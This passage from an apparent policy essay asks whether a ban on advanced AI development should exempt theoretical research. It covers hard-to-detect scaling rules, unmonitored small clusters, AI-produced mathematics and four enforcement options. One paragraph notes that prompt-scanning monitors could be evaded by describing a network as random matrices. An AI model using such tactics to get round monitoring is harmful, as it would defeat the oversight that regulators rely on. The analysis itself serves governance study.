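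The check would work well for new algorithms. If Muon had been invented after the agreement began, a reviewer would see the extra matrix multiplications in the code. A new scaling rule would be harder to find, because an engineer can do the calculation on paper and enter the results as plain numbers. The reviewer would see a learning rate of 0.001 for the embeddings and 0.0000625 for the hidden layers, and couldn't tell whether they came from a theorem or from trial and error. The advice in the Chinchilla study is even harder to detect, because it comes down to two numbers, the number of weights and the amount of text. Reviewers could ask for records of how the developer chose each setting, or fix some settings in advance, but the most useful products of theory and near-theory so far are rules for choosing settings, which are hard to detect in code.

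Small clusters are the other weakness. The 16 H100 chips that MIRI's draft would leave unmonitored could carry out about 2 × 10²³ FLOP in a year. A single run of that size would be illegal but unmonitored. If unrestricted AI research made training five times as efficient, the hidden run would match one at the draft's upper limit of 10²⁴ FLOP with the old methods. If efficiency tripled every year, that would take about a year and a half. If only theory were unrestricted and it produced a single twofold saving, the same run would match one of 4 × 10²³ FLOP, well under the limit. Control at the point of use is therefore much safer for theory alone than for all AI research.

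The check could also delay safety methods, since they would be new too. If Hoogland is right that alignment mostly uses existing algorithms with different data, many of these methods would pass a review of algorithms. Scher's separate proposal to review training data might still stop them.

### When AI systems produce the mathematics

The discussion so far mostly assumes that theorists are people. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased AI model. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company posed about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. The average result took as much computation as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The manuscripts include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a well-known problem in theoretical computer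 science.

Mathematicians have not confirmed most of this. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts for errors in less than 24 hours, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A wrong sign in one argument caused the withdrawals, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, and the company also revised 14 other manuscripts. Many of the proofs come with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each logical step. But about half the results appeared without full verification, according to a company representative quoted in Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

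Doubtful proofs are more useful for capabilities than for safety. An engineer who gets a scaling rule from an unreliable system can test it on a few small models the same day and discard it if it fails. A proof that a model will never behave dangerously is useful only if it is correct and its assumptions fit the real model. Lean can check the proof's logic but not whether its assumptions fit the model. Mint also reports doubts about whether people can follow AI-written solutions well enough to build on them, and a regulator would have to follow a safety argument before relying on it.

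Simon and colleagues expect progress to come from people working with AI systems, and argue that human oversight will need a theory that humans can read. If they are right, human theorists will remain valuable for safety even when machines can prove more theorems. Proving open conjectures is also different from noticing which questions about wide networks are worth asking, so the manuscripts are only indirect evidence that an AI system could have invented μP.

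Automation would weaken several of the mechanisms that could enforce a ban on theory. An AI system has no colleague who might report it. Reviewers would also struggle with the volume. The nuclear reviewers of 1947 handled about ten documents each, and at that rate 722 manuscripts would occupy 72 people for a year. Scher proposes software that scans what people ask AI systems and what the systems answer. This would cover only monitored chips, and a user could describe a network as a product of random matrices without mentioning AI. He also proposes limiting computer code to 5% of a model's training data, but that wouldn't obviously stop a model from doing mathematics.

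Scher notes that monitoring a machine raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring a mathematician. Governments could exempt theoretical work by people and restrict large-scale theoretical work by AI systems, which would preserve most of the freedom of inquiry while slowing the fastest source of new results. This distinction would be hard to apply when a mathematician used an AI system for part of a proof.

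### Four policies compared

| Policy | Safety benefit lost | Capability leaked | Intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full exemption | None | Every saving that theorists find, and some relabelled engineering | Low: officials only decide what counts as theory |
| No exemption | High, unless the ban permits safety work separately | Little from open research, more from secret projects | High: notes, conversations and use of AI systems |
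| Exemption with monitoring | Some, through delays and refused papers | Results whose use the reviewers don't foresee, and unregistered work | Moderate: registration and review before publication |
| Free research, restricted use | Little, if safety methods get quick approval | New methods on hidden chips, and settings that look like ordinary tuning | Low for theorists, high for owners of large clusters |

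A full exemption makes sense if theory continues to save as little compute as it has so far. It would have allowed *Tensor Programs IV*, Hayou's proof and singular learning theory, but lawyers would have disputed whether it covered *Tensor Programs V* and the Chinchilla study. The risk is that engineers displaced by the ban would move into theory and make it more productive.

Refusing theory any exemption is hard to defend on the present evidence. It would make sense only if progress in capabilities depended on a new theoretical insight and progress in alignment did not. Murfet, who has thought about the question more than most, believed nearly the opposite. This policy is also the hardest to enforce and would hinder law-abiding safety researchers the most.

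The other two policies, monitoring and restricted use, differ in when officials have to judge a theorem. Under monitoring, a reviewer has to predict what a theorem might be good for before anybody has used it. Under restricted use, she can wait until an engineer puts the method into a large training run, when its purpose is much clearer. Waiting is easier and leaves theorists alone, but the theorems are published in the meantime, which can't be undone. If hidden clusters turned out to be more common than governments had thought, governments could tighten the rules on chips, but they couldn't make the theorems secret again. Monitoring lets officials put off the decision to publish, since they can withhold a paper and release it later.

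Governments could start by restricting the use of most theory and reserve pre-publication review for papers that give a new rule for training large models. This approach would last only if governments could reliably find hidden computing clusters, and Scher knows of no method for doing so.
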